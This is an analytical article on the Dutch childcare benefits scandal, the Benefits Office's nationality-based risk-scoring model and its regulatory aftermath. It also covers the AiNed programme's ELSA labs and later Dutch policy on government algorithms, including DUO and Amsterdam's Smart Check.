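# The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the AiNed programme's responsible AI agenda

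## The scandal and the risk-scoring model, 2005 to 2021

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the Dutch Tax Administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and wrongly recovered benefits from them. The scandal led Prime Minister Mark Rutte's third cabinet to resign in January 2021. The unit responsible was the Benefits Office (Toeslagen), the part of the Tax Administration that grants, pays, checks and recovers benefits. From 2013 it used a self-learning algorithm, the risk classification model, to select applications for closer inspection. For several years the model counted the lack of Dutch nationality against an applicant. AiNed, the multi-year national AI programme, was seeking funding when the cabinet fell. The Netherlands AI Coalition, a public-private partnership, helped to draw up the programme, and the National Growth Fund, a state investment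 fund, pays for it.

The risk-scoring model was only part of the scandal, though people often describe it as a story about an algorithm. Parents could lose everything even if the model had played no part in their case. Understanding how the scandal affected Dutch thinking about AI therefore requires separating the harm caused by the model from the harm that law and officials caused without it.

### An advance first, a check later

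Childcare benefit repays parents who work or study part of what they spend on registered childcare. According to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the July 2020 investigation report of the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP), about 583,000 households received it. The law governing its payment took effect on 1 September 2005. The system rests on trust, and it was a political choice to pay first and check later. Parents apply for costs they have only just incurred or have yet to incur, and the Benefits Office pays an advance within eight weeks, before it can check anything. It usually checks long after the payments, and claims money back if it finds a difference.

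Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) put the reimbursement at up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for low-income households, against a third for high-income ones. At the 96 per cent rate, a family with a childcare bill of €1,000 a month would receive €11,520 a year in advances and pay €480 itself. The Benefits Office read the law to mean that a late or incomplete payment of that €480, or a missing signature on the contract with the childcare provider, was enough to reclaim the whole €11,520 and stop all further payments. Because poorer families received larger advances, they also faced larger debts. The Council of State, the highest court for disputes of this kind, upheld this all-or-nothing reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

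After marking a parent as a fraudster, officials added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without verifying it, if the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000 in total. Parents with that label could no longer repay in instalments. The family in the example exceeds both thresholds.

### The turn to fraud control

From 2011, political choices increasingly moved the Benefits Office towards fighting fraud. What the press called the "Bulgarian fraud" hardened attitudes. A criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, opened bank accounts, collected benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. In 2013 the Tax Administration set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team from several of its units that pursued "facilitators", people who deliberately organise benefit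 fraud.

For childcare benefit, this mostly meant childcare agencies. According to the AP, an investigation started with a tip from, for example, the municipal health service, the police or another part of the Tax Administration. A tip might report that childminders' hours did not add up, that there were too many children in one home, that contracts were incomplete, or that someone had logged in for several applicants from the same internet address. The Benefits Office and CAF then pulled data on the parents connected with the tip, so a parent could come under suspicion because of who looked after their children. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families who had used one such agency and found that the Benefits Office's treatment of them had been disproportionately harsh. An advisory committee later concluded that the office had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and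 overstepped them.

The Tax Administration also had to show that the benefits it seized covered the cost of its new fraud detection methods. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive to seize as much as possible, whether or not the accusation was correct. Parents who asked what they had got wrong, or which document was missing, often got no answer. Some parents lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or the mortgage.

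Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. The affair did not reach a wide public until 2018, and parliament did not appoint a committee of investigation until July 2020. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the committee blamed ministers and officials, a legislature that had left little room for individual hardship, and the administrative courts that had upheld the harsh practice. The cabinet resigned the following month. In its response to the report, it also admitted that the Tax Administration had been more likely to investigate parents with a non-Dutch or dual nationality. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024.

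Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply for redress, and 69,577 did. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) records that the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims by 31 December 2025. Compensation starts at €30,000 and averages about €40,400. The count depends a good deal on how thoroughly officials assess each case, since a fuller assessment identified as victims some 14,740 parents whom a quick first test had missed. The count is also contested. In July 2026 the state secretary acknowledged in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that a recent Council of State ruling and newspaper reports of possible overcompensation had rightly raised questions in parliament.

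### How the model scored an application

The director of the Benefits Office told the AP that the risk classification model was meant to catch mistakes at the advance stage and so spare parents large repayments later. In theory, it would remedy the main weakness of the advance system.

Staff trained the model on examples of applications that had proved correct or incorrect. The model compared them on several dozen indicators, including the distance between the home and the childcare location and the applicant's number of children. Training produced a scorecard that assigned points to each possible value of each indicator. Each month the model used the scorecard to add up the points for new applications and changes, producing a risk score between 0 and 1 for each. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the closer its score was to 1. An application could reach a high total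 only by scoring points on several indicators.

The 100 applications with the highest scores then went to staff for manual review. The Benefits Office also described the rule differently, saying that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and added the highest-scoring ones below that, which could give a different number of cases. Most of the rest were approved and paid automatically. For the selected applications, the office could hold back the advance while staff checked the details, telephoned the parent, asked for documents or invited the parent to a counter. From time to time staff added new examples and retrained the model, which added some indicators and dropped others.

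Because a person reviewed every application the model selected, the AP classed the model as profiling and did not test it against the limits that European data protection law, the GDPR, sets on fully automated decisions. But the reviewer knew only that the model had selected an application, not why, and so could not discount a bad reason for suspicion.

The AP's report reproduces one line of the May 2018 scorecard, which shows how nationality affected the score. Code 1, together with missing and unknown values, added 8 points, while code 0 subtracted 1. Two otherwise identical applications could therefore differ by nine points. The extract does not explain the codes, but the director told the AP that not having Dutch nationality raised the estimated risk and was never sufficient by itself for a high score. The line does not show how heavily nine points weighed against the other few dozen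 indicators.

### Dutch or not Dutch, and the matter of dual nationality

The model's nationality indicator had two settings, Dutch and not Dutch. A parent with both Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch, so the model did not penalise parents for dual nationality, although it is often said to have done so. If a parent had no Dutch nationality, the model did not consider which other nationality they had. The AP could document the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018. The Tax Administration dates it back to 2013, but no training rounds before March 2016 are documented. The Tax Administration says it dropped the indicator because, from the middle of 2018, the indicator no longer helped to predict which applications were wrong.

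The AP accepted that the Benefits Office needed to know applicants' nationality to decide who was entitled to childcare benefit, but the model's indicator was crude. A Polish parent registered with a Dutch municipality and a Ghanaian parent with a valid residence permit have the same right to the benefit as a Dutch parent, other conditions being equal, yet the model grouped both with people who had no right to it. An indicator that combined nationality with registration or residence status would have predicted entitlement better and intruded less. Because this alternative existed, the AP held that the model's use of nationality was unnecessary and therefore unlawful. It also held that the use was discriminatory, because the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse than comparable Dutch applicants and the Benefits Office could offer no objective justification.

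Dual nationality does come up elsewhere in the affair, which probably explains the confusion. The population register used to pass on the second nationality of Dutch citizens, and the Benefits Office kept those records after it stopped receiving new ones. In May 2018 its system still held records of 1.4 million people with dual nationality. The Benefits Office didn't need this information to decide on a benefit, since Dutch nationality is enough for entitlement regardless of any second nationality. The AP found the storage unlawful. In July 2017 the Tax Administration had told the AP that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The director of the Benefits Office conceded in April 2019 that this statement had been incorrect and incomplete.

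Officials also used nationality, including second nationalities, to search for organised fraud. In July 2013 the Benefits Office ordered a monthly count of applications by nationality, to see whether any group was suddenly more active. After a tip about a childcare agency, staff requested the nationalities of the parents involved and, from 2014, listed them in an internal summary, on the theory that a "homogeneous" group might point to organised abuse. The AP reviewed these summaries and found nothing in them to support the theory.

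In early 2014, officials made two requests for data, each covering every applicant of a particular nationality. The first followed a tip about false deductions for charitable gifts in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, sent from one internet address that investigators linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The suspicion was that someone was taking advantage of Ghanaians. The Benefits Office responded by searching for all Ghanaian nationals who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, 6,047 of whom had claimed childcare benefit. In its summary, the office found no clear link between nationality and abuse and considered location a likelier explanation. Amnesty International writes that the alert led to an investigation of all 6,047. The AP established that the search and the summary were made, but could not confirm the agency's statement that no further investigation of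 Ghanaian applicants had followed. The second request concerned 363 Bulgarian applicants and came after two citizen service numbers from an old fraud case had become active again. The office classed 246 of these applicants as risky and decided to send them a letter.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) judged all these uses of nationality in fraud detection unlawful and discriminatory, and the two single-nationality searches "extremely improper". In November 2021 the AP, in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), fined the Minister of Finance, who is legally responsible for the Benefits Office's data, a total of €2.75 million. The fine covers the stored dual nationalities, the indicator in the model and the use of nationality in fraud detection. The minister had admitted the violations. He said that the higher chance of a manual check for non-Dutch parents should never have happened.

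### Racial profiling and the feedback loop

The AP found too little evidence of racial discrimination, because the Benefits Office had not combined nationality with data such as country of birth, and because the AP could not establish that the office had intended to distinguish people by race or ethnicity or could have foreseen that it would. Amnesty International considers this view too narrow. It argues that nationality is in practice part of ethnicity, and that an agency which raises the risk score of everyone without a Dutch passport assumes that such people are more inclined to break the rules, which is racial profiling whatever the variable is called. The Dutch government replied that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejects this and is surely right, because asking whether someone is Dutch is asking about nationality, even if the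 answer can only be yes or no.

The disagreement between Amnesty and the AP is harder to settle. They agree about what the model did but differ over whether calling it racial discrimination requires intent or foreseeability. Part of Amnesty's case rests on evidence from outside the model, such as officials referring to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". This is good evidence about the culture of the Tax Administration but weaker evidence about the scorecard, which counted a Dutch citizen from Curaçao as Dutch.

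Amnesty also argues that the model reinforced existing inequalities. This could have happened through a feedback loop. If officials checked foreign parents more often than others, they would find more mistakes among them simply because they looked there. A model trained on those mistakes would rate foreign parents as riskier and send more of them to be checked. The minister told the AP that the nationality indicator had been added to the model because of what earlier inspections had found, which lends the claim some support. Whether the loop occurred, and how strongly, depends on how the Benefits Office chose its training examples. A random sample of applications would have largely broken the loop, while a file of past suspects would have strengthened it, and the AP's description of the training does not settle which was used. A continuing loop should have made nationality look increasingly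 predictive, so the fact that the indicator had stopped predicting anything by 2018 is a small piece of evidence against it.

Amnesty's description of the model as a "black box" needs a similar qualification. It fits for reviewers and for parents, who could not find out why they were under scrutiny, but less well for the agency's analysts, who had scorecards listing the indicators and the points for each. Anyone with access to the scorecard could have read the line on nationality and objected.

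### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty does not claim that the discriminatory practices it describes caused all the harm, and it calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. The case numbers are consistent with this. At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent about 3,100 cases to manual review between March 2016 and October 2018, and fewer than 7,000 even counting from January 2013. The state has recognised 43,753 victims. The comparison is rough, because the total may have been higher if staff did check everything that scored above 0.8, and many of the parents they checked will have come to no harm. Still, to account for most of the victims, the model would have had to select several times as many applications as the monthly figure implies.

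CAF's cases started from tips, and the Tax Administration told the AP that CAF did not use the model to select them. But investigators occasionally checked whether many of the parents connected with a tip had high risk scores, which were based partly on nationality. The model could therefore strengthen an existing suspicion.

Most of the damage seems to have come from what happened after families were selected for checks, however they were selected. A false alarm does not ruin anyone if the worst that can follow is a request for a document and a few weeks' delay. But the all-or-nothing reading of the law turned a missing signature into a debt of a year's benefit, officials labelled parents grossly negligent and left letters unanswered, and the courts declined for years to intervene. The families in the CAF cases would have suffered this even without the model, and under a milder law the model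 would still have been discriminatory but much less destructive.

The discrimination still mattered, because it affected parents whether or not they ended up in debt. A non-Dutch parent whose application passed the manual check without correction owed the state nothing afterwards, but had been more likely to be checked than a Dutch parent with the same application.

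## How AiNed and its ELSA labs were designed, 2019 to 2021

AiNed's ELSA labs are research partnerships that study the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI in a practical setting. They are the part of AiNed that most resembles a response to the benefits scandal, but they were planned about a year before the cabinet resigned. Four months before the resignation, a state secretary submitted the bid that paid for them. The designers could have had the affair in mind, since it had been in the news since 2018, but their documents give little sign of it.

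### What came before the resignation

In the autumn of 2019 the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy published its Strategic Action Plan for AI, which relied on close cooperation between government and business to exploit the technology's economic and social opportunities. The Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC) was founded the same year, and by 2021 more than 400 organisations had joined it. At the end of 2019 Emile Aarts, a computer scientist at Tilburg University, took charge of its working group on human-centric AI, and the coalition presented its first plans for ELSA labs. According to the coalition's *All the signs are in place for ELSA Labs* (2021), it proposed the labs because developers usually involved citizens only at the very end, when it was often too late for major changes. This criticism fits the benefits model well, but it was about AI development in general, and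 the AP did not publish its findings on the model until July 2020.

Soon after these first plans, civil rights organisations won a case against the state over another government system, System Risk Indication (SyRI). SyRI linked files from several public bodies to flag people for possible benefit, tax or labour fraud, and was separate from the Benefits Office's risk classification model. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found that this law did not fairly balance that aim against the intrusion into people's lives. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so outsiders could not check how SyRI reached its results. The court also saw a risk of discrimination,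 because the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for economic affairs, submitted the AiNed bid to the National Growth Fund in September 2020, according to the later decision to subsidise the programme's management (du Chatenier and Netten, *Besluit tot verlening subsidie*, 2022). Two months later the Netherlands AI Coalition presented her with a manifesto on human-centric AI, which it summarises in English in *A call for sensible and responsible AI applications*. The summary raises the question of whether algorithms and data contain prejudices and exclude people, and presents ELSA labs as the instrument the Netherlands will use to develop AI responsibly. It mentions neither the benefits scandal nor SyRI, although the AP had published its report on the benefits model only four months earlier.

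The ministers managing the fund forwarded the bid to its independent advisory committee on 13 or 14 January 2021. The Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds' *Rapport eerste beoordelingsronde* (2021) gives both dates. The cabinet resigned on 15 January. The concept, the bid and the manifesto therefore came before the resignation, and the assessment, the award and the position paper on the labs came after it.

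A caretaker cabinet approved the money in April, as Computable's *Quantum Delta spekkoper bij Nationaal Groeifonds* (2021) noted. The Minister of Finance, one of the fund's two managers, was also legally responsible for the Benefits Office's data. This documented institutional link between the scandal and AiNed probably had no effect on the programme's content. The two managers adopted the committee's advice in full in their letter to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de ministers van Economische Zaken en Klimaat en Financiën*, 2021), and explained that they checked proposals only for conflicts with cabinet policy.

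### What AiNed asked for and what it got

The Growth Fund had €20 billion to spend over five years on investments that would raise long-term economic growth. AiNed's backers budgeted €2.1 billion for 2021 to 2027 and wanted half of it from the fund. They submitted only the first phase for assessment, asking the fund for €345.3 million of its €698 million cost. Within that phase, they budgeted €40 million for ELSA labs and asked the fund for €24 million of that, about 7 per cent of their total request. They asked for twice as much to develop AI curricula.

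The committee saw great unused potential in AI but found the programme, with its twelve instruments, too broad and complex. It limited the fund's contribution to 80 per cent of the request, or €276 million, and advised an immediate start on four instruments: the ELSA labs, a talent programme and two forms of European cooperation. Those four received €44 million at once and were promised another €44 million if the first year went well. The committee held back the remaining €188 million until the applicants had a sharper plan for the rest of the programme.

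Later decisions reduced the total, which is why published figures for AiNed differ.

| Decision | What changed | Maximum from the fund |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | €44 million granted, €44 million conditional, €188 million reserved | €276 million |
| April 2022 | €116.5 million of the reserve granted, €71.5 million lapsed | €204.5 million |
| June 2024 | €28.5 million of the conditional sum granted, €15.5 million lapsed | €189 million |

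In *AiNed* (2022), the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds still found the programme fragmented and agreed to pay for one large application project instead of six. This reduced the programme's funding to €204.5 million, according to the Netherlands AI Coalition's programme page.

The labs' initial share was around €10 million, according to *Elsa labs for Human Centric Innovation in AI*, the Netherlands AI Coalition's position paper of July 2021. Anne Fleur van Veenstra, Liesbet van Zoonen and Natali Helberger, who edited it, took the allocation as a sign that the fund gave the labs priority. Judging by the figures, the labs appear to have got their money earlier than other parts of AiNed, but not a larger share. The request for the four early instruments was €110.5 million in total, and the €88 million for them is 80 per cent of that, the same reduction as for the whole programme. An equal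 cut would have left the labs with €19.2 million, and half of that at the start would have been €9.6 million, close to the reported €10 million.

The labs' second instalment was €8 million. In its *Advies voorwaardelijke toekenningen en reserveringen* (2024), the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds called the labs more important than ever, but observed that the plans now seemed to concentrate on legal aspects. It asked the applicants to keep the ethical and social aspects in view.

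### The economic case for the labs

The committee drew on an analysis by the government's economic planning bureau, CPB, which criticised much of the bid (CPB 2021). The applicants had claimed that AI could add 1.6 per cent to GDP, but this was the potential of AI in the whole economy, not the effect of their programme. They had not substantiated the costs of the programme's parts, and for several of these CPB could not tell whether a subsidy was needed.

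CPB did find public money justified for the ELSA labs. Knowledge about the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI is useful to society but hard to sell, so companies have little reason to pay for it. AI can also harm people outside the company that uses it. CPB's examples were reduced privacy, automated discriminatory decisions and fake news that people cannot distinguish from real news. Private parties would probably consider such effects only to the extent that they had financial consequences.

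CPB's analysis comes closest to the scandal where it mentions automated discriminatory decisions, but the resemblance is limited. CPB was writing about a market failure, whereas the Benefits Office was a public authority that answered to ministers and parliament. CPB also observed that some applications had turned out to discriminate although nobody had explicitly designed them to, and called this an unforeseen side effect. That description fits the benefits model poorly, because the model used nationality as an explicit indicator.

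CPB also thought the labs could resolve the doubts about the law that kept many companies from sharing data. This would help AI developers get more data, whereas the benefits scandal had exposed an authority that kept data it did not need.

The bid also required every AiNed project to put a human-centric approach first or explain why that was not relevant. The committee thought this too weak and asked for stronger ethical and social requirements.

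### Human values, public values and the risk of becoming a handmaiden

The position paper starts with the history of ELSA research, which its editors trace to the human genome project of the 1990s, when biologists on the project felt a need to study the effects of their work on society. Similar projects followed in nanotechnology, neuroscience and robotics. But researchers in Norwegian programmes complained that funders too often added ELSA work to an innovation programme whose aims were already fixed, and used it to gain legitimacy. Others warned that ELSA researchers could become the "handmaidens" of new technologies.

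The warning applies to AiNed because the Growth Fund existed to promote growth, and the labs were a small part of a programme to speed up the use of AI. Van Veenstra, van Zoonen and Helberger write that "aspects", the neutral reading of the A in ELSA, suits the Growth Fund better than "implications" or "issues". They report the criticism fairly but propose no specific safeguard, such as a lab's right to advise against building a system.

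The editors mainly argue that human-centric AI, as usually understood, is too narrow. Designers focus on the individual user, often a consumer, and lawyers focus on that person's rights. Both can neglect public values, which concern what a society wants from its institutions. Scholars have counted 72 such values, many of which can conflict, so no developer can settle them once and build them in. The editors therefore criticise two planning models that the fund had recommended, because both assume that a technology moves in a straight line from development to acceptance and impact. They want continuous learning instead, with changes to a system both before and after its introduction.

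Conflict is central to this approach. The editors consider it untenable, in a polarised country, to assume that reasonable groups will talk through their differences, as much thinking about technology and society does. They propose "contestability by design", which means building systems that can respond to opposition and that several groups can influence. This depends on transparency, and they criticise organisations for often arranging it only afterwards.

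The editors also want citizens to take part, but acknowledge that this is hard. Volunteers tend to have time, means and an interest in the subject, and a serious discussion of AI requires some basic knowledge. Involving citizens would have been especially hard for a system like the benefits model, because the parents with the most to contribute, those with large debts and unanswered letters, would have been unlikely to volunteer for a workshop on algorithms.

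### The seven requirements and the benefits model

The coalition turned these ideas into seven requirements that a partnership had to meet to qualify as an ELSA lab. The table compares each requirement with what the AP established about the benefits model.

| Requirement | The benefits model |
|---|---|
| Address a socially relevant issue aimed at sustainable prosperity | Would have passed. Its stated purpose was to spare parents large repayments. |
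| Collect validated and documented insights with various stakeholders | Would have failed. There is no documentation of training rounds before March 2016, and parents had no part in the work. |
| Develop solutions through design thinking, with improvement cycles in real-life settings | Would have passed in part. Staff retrained the model on real applications, but to predict mistakes better, not to treat parents better. |
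| Use data-heavy techniques and algorithms | Would have passed. The requirement concerns method and protects nobody. |
| Give government, business, researchers and citizens equal responsibility | Would have failed. The Benefits Office controlled the model. |
| Share insights and solutions with stakeholders and society | Would have failed. Even reviewers did not know why the model had selected an application. |
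| Scale up solutions so that they affect society | Would have passed, to parents' cost. The model scored new applications every month. |

The three clear failures all concern which outsiders take part and what they can find out. On these points the requirements could have made a difference, because researchers or a parents' organisation would have had a chance to see the scorecard.

But none of the seven requirements obliges a lab to show that its system does not discriminate, or that the people it affects can challenge it. This omission is odd in a paper that argues so strongly for contestability, even though the law already prohibited discrimination and the requirements applied to research partnerships rather than government agencies. The editors cite a government guide to non-discrimination by design and list non-discrimination among the European principles for AI. But in the requirements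 they translate contestability into the "quadruple helix", a partnership of government, business, research institutions and citizens. Including citizens in such a partnership would not have helped an individual parent find out why the model had selected their application, or reverse the decision. The labs also could not have softened the all-or-nothing reading of the law.

### European policy as the rival explanation

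The coalition itself attributed its human-centric approach to European policy. In its summary of the manifesto, it named the European framework for trustworthy AI as the basis and called human-centric AI a "third way" between American big tech and state control in the East. CPB also linked the bid's human-centric focus to current European policy and to legislation it expected from the European Commission. When the award came, Cees Oudshoorn, chair of the coalition's strategy team, told the Netherlands AI Coalition that the Netherlands would benefit from AI "in a European way". The position paper also aligns the labs with the European focus on fundamental rights and public values.

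The scandal, by contrast, is absent from CPB's analysis, the ministers' letter of April 2021, the committee's 2022 advice on AiNed and the position paper. Its absence from the first three means little, because CPB, the ministers and the committee had to judge a proposal largely by its contribution to growth. It is more surprising in the position paper, which appeared six months after the resignation and deals with power, opposition and citizens' rights. The paper's examples of public resistance to technology are the protests against 5G, drones, wind turbines, vaccines and AI itself.

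The scandal may still have made officials and researchers more receptive to the labs. Public outrage can influence a decision without being mentioned in the documents, and Dutch readers in 2021 did not need to be told about the scandal. But European policy explains the vocabulary and fits the dates, and the participants themselves gave this explanation.

AiNed's choice of sectors also suggests that the programme was not designed in response to the scandal. For its first phase, it selected mobility and logistics, energy, high-tech industry, and health and care. A response to the scandal would more likely have included social security or taxation. The labs had more freedom, since partnerships could propose their own subjects in open calls.

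## Rules and disputes over government algorithms, 2021 to 2026

The benefits scandal is much more prominent in the debate over the government's own algorithms than in AiNed's papers. Regulators, members of parliament and campaigners cited it when they argued about how public bodies should choose people for checks. Between 2021 and 2023 the government introduced a design guide, a human rights assessment, a public register and a coordinating regulator. But agencies kept using risk profiles, and in 2026 an official commission asked the government to stop.

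### Guidance, a register and a coordinator

In June 2021, five months after the cabinet resigned, three ministries published a guide to non-discrimination by design. It explains how to avoid unlawful discrimination at each stage of building a system, from defining the problem and collecting data to testing the result. The Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), a human rights assessment commissioned by the Ministry of the Interior, followed in July. Officials, lawyers and developers fill it in together, recording why the agency wants an algorithm, which data it will use and how staff will act on the output. They then identify the human rights at stake and weigh any intrusion on them against the algorithm's aim.

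An IAMA on the benefits model would have required the Benefits Office to write down why it needed nationality, and someone might have noticed that residence status would serve better. But it could not have forced the office to change anything. Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* ("Algorithm policy cannot prevent a new benefits scandal", 2023) describes both instruments as voluntary. In March 2022 the lower house adopted a motion to make the IAMA compulsory before agencies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. By November 2023 the cabinet had not implemented the motion and seemed to be waiting for the European Union's AI Act. Amnesty objected that the Act might exempt policing and border control.

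Amnesty lists the guide and the IAMA among the steps the government took after the scandal, but this does not establish that the scandal prompted them. The evidence is stronger for the measures the cabinet announced in 2022, which Amnesty says were a response to *Xenophobic Machines* and were meant to prevent a repeat of the scandal.

The algorithm register is a public website on which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands wants watchdog to reduce bias in artificial intelligence* gives the scandal as the reason the government wanted to protect citizens' control over their digital lives, and presents the register and a new regulator as part of that effort. This is the magazine's explanation, not a quotation from Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible. The article also quotes Pascal Wiggers, a researcher who works with an ELSA lab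 on AI, media and democracy, as saying that the affair had made the problems of AI "painfully clear", but his remark does not show that the lab was set up because of the scandal.

Registration is largely voluntary, and agencies decide for themselves how risky their systems are. In 2025 the foundation Algorithm Audit found that agencies had rated only 13 of 370 government algorithms as high-risk, and it disputed their ratings. The figures appear in *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme (state commission against discrimination and racism). The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens again rated progress on registration "insufficient" in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) and called for a legal duty to register.

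Even a compulsory register depends on accurate entries. The officials who misinformed the AP about nationality in 2017 could have repeated the mistake in the register if no one outside the agency had compared their entry with the scorecard.

The AP is responsible for that kind of inspection and has coordinated the oversight of algorithms since 2023. Its new directorate monitors risks across sectors and reports on them periodically. The AP already had binding powers to investigate and fine agencies under data protection law, which it had used over the benefits model. The coordinating role mainly gave it a wider view of risks across sectors. Amnesty considered its mandate and resources too small, and in July 2023 the directorate itself found that the country lacked mature, binding instruments for controlling risky algorithms.

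The cabinet justified these measures by pointing to AI's potential as well as to past harm. In the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' letter *Coalities voor de digitale samenleving* (2023), van Huffelen wrote that the cabinet had invested in standards, transparency and oversight because AI's social and economic potential was so great. She cited the register and the regulator as examples, then listed the ELSA labs among the programmes meant to put the Netherlands among Europe's leaders in responsible AI. The letter therefore documents a connection between the labs and the government's algorithm policy.

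### The 2024 inquiry and the proposed ban

The second parliamentary inquiry looked well beyond algorithms in its early 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"). According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, the committee concluded that cabinet and parliament had failed, government services had acted illegally and the legal system had fallen short. It found that members of parliament had voted for bad laws, that they and the press had goaded each other into demanding tougher enforcement, and that several government services had recorded nationality as a risk factor. The committee warned that the patterns behind the scandal persisted and that another could happen at any moment.

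Amnesty's main demand was narrower. It wanted the government to establish that agencies may never use ethnicity, nationality or other data about origin in automated profiles used to look for possible offenders. It relied on a February 2023 ruling against the Koninklijke Marechaussee, the force that carries out border checks. The Hague Court of Appeal held that ethnicity may play no part in selecting people for these checks, even alongside other factors. The cabinet treated the ruling as limited to the Marechaussee and maintained that there could be weighty reasons for using ethnicity or nationality in a particular case.

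The ruling weakens the Benefits Office's defence that nationality alone was never enough for a high risk score. Under the court's reasoning, combining a forbidden criterion with others does not make it acceptable. However, the ruling does not fully settle the matter, because the case was about ethnicity and the benefits model used nationality.

Amnesty's proposed ban would have removed nationality from the scorecard but done little for families who came under suspicion because of a tip about their childcare agency. The inquiry's proposals, which included a right to personal contact with officials and more time to object, would have helped those families more but would not have ended unequal selection. Most of the damage came after selection, so the inquiry's diagnosis explains more of the harm, though Amnesty's ban addresses the discrimination more directly.

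In 2024 a large majority of the lower house voted to adopt all the inquiry's recommendations, but the cabinet did not adopt them all. In the debate of 15 January 2025, the opposition member Stultiens said the cabinet had refused proposals including the committee's call to raise the AP's budget to €100 million, the right to personal contact and a twelve-month period for objections (Tweede Kamer, 2025). His colleague Dijk blamed the refusals on money.

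### Discrimination without a nationality indicator

Amnesty's ban would not have covered the algorithm used by the student-finance agency DUO. DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents, and from 2012 it used the algorithm to choose which of them to check for fraud. The algorithm considered a student's type of education, age and distance from the parental home. None of these describes a student's origin, but students with a migration background were more likely to be checked. The minister of education stopped the algorithm in June 2023, and in 2024 DUO apologised for indirect discrimination.

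Discrimination is indirect when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. Amnesty noted that nobody had an overview of government algorithms that had this effect, which was partly why it wanted a compulsory human rights assessment. In DUO's case, such an assessment would have had to compare the results for different groups of students, because none of the listed criteria mentioned migration.

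In its annual report for 2023, the AP cited DUO and judged that "very little has changed" since the scandal. The AP also criticised the benefits agency UWV for illegally using an algorithm to detect unemployment benefit fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). AP chair Aleid Wolfsen said such cases were probably "just the tip of the iceberg". The AP was asking for a bigger budget at the time, so it had an interest in a gloomy assessment. The two examples show that the problem extended beyond the Tax Administration, but not how common it was.

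### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes when it built Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), published by MIT Technology Review. The city hoped Smart Check would treat applicants more equally than caseworkers did and lead to fewer needless investigations.

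Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic adds to a score. In these respects, Smart Check was better designed than the benefits model.

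The model's first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. It was trained on earlier investigations and could reproduce their biases without using nationality as an input. The team then reweighted the training data so that cases in which investigators had found errors by applicants of non-Western background counted for less, and comparable cases involving applicants of Western background counted for more. In tests after this correction, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at about the same rate.

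Amsterdam then ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did but was no better at finding those that deserved investigation. The city had promised a fairer and more effective system, but the pilot showed neither improvement, and the city ended the project.

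The most likely lesson is that a correction fitted to old cases may not hold for new applicants. Some results from a pilot of this size could be due to chance, especially differences between smaller groups, so the pilot cannot prove that a fair model is impossible. But the city had set goals for the model beforehand, and it stopped when the model did not meet them.

Amsterdam's tests also required data on applicants' backgrounds, which an agency may have no right to store. The AP had found the Benefits Office's records of dual nationality unlawful, but nobody can measure whether a model disadvantages people of a particular origin without some data of this kind. In July 2026 the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, told parliament that several projects were examining this problem. According to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2026), one will examine what it would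 take to offer CPB's scan for selective effects to the whole government.

### The call for a halt

On 7 May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme) called on the government to stop its current and planned uses of data-driven profiling. It used the term to mean selecting and categorising people by shared characteristics or behaviour derived from data. The commission writes that the benefits scandal was part of the reason for its creation in 2022, and that its instructions on profiling came from two parliamentary motions of April 2021 and April 2022.

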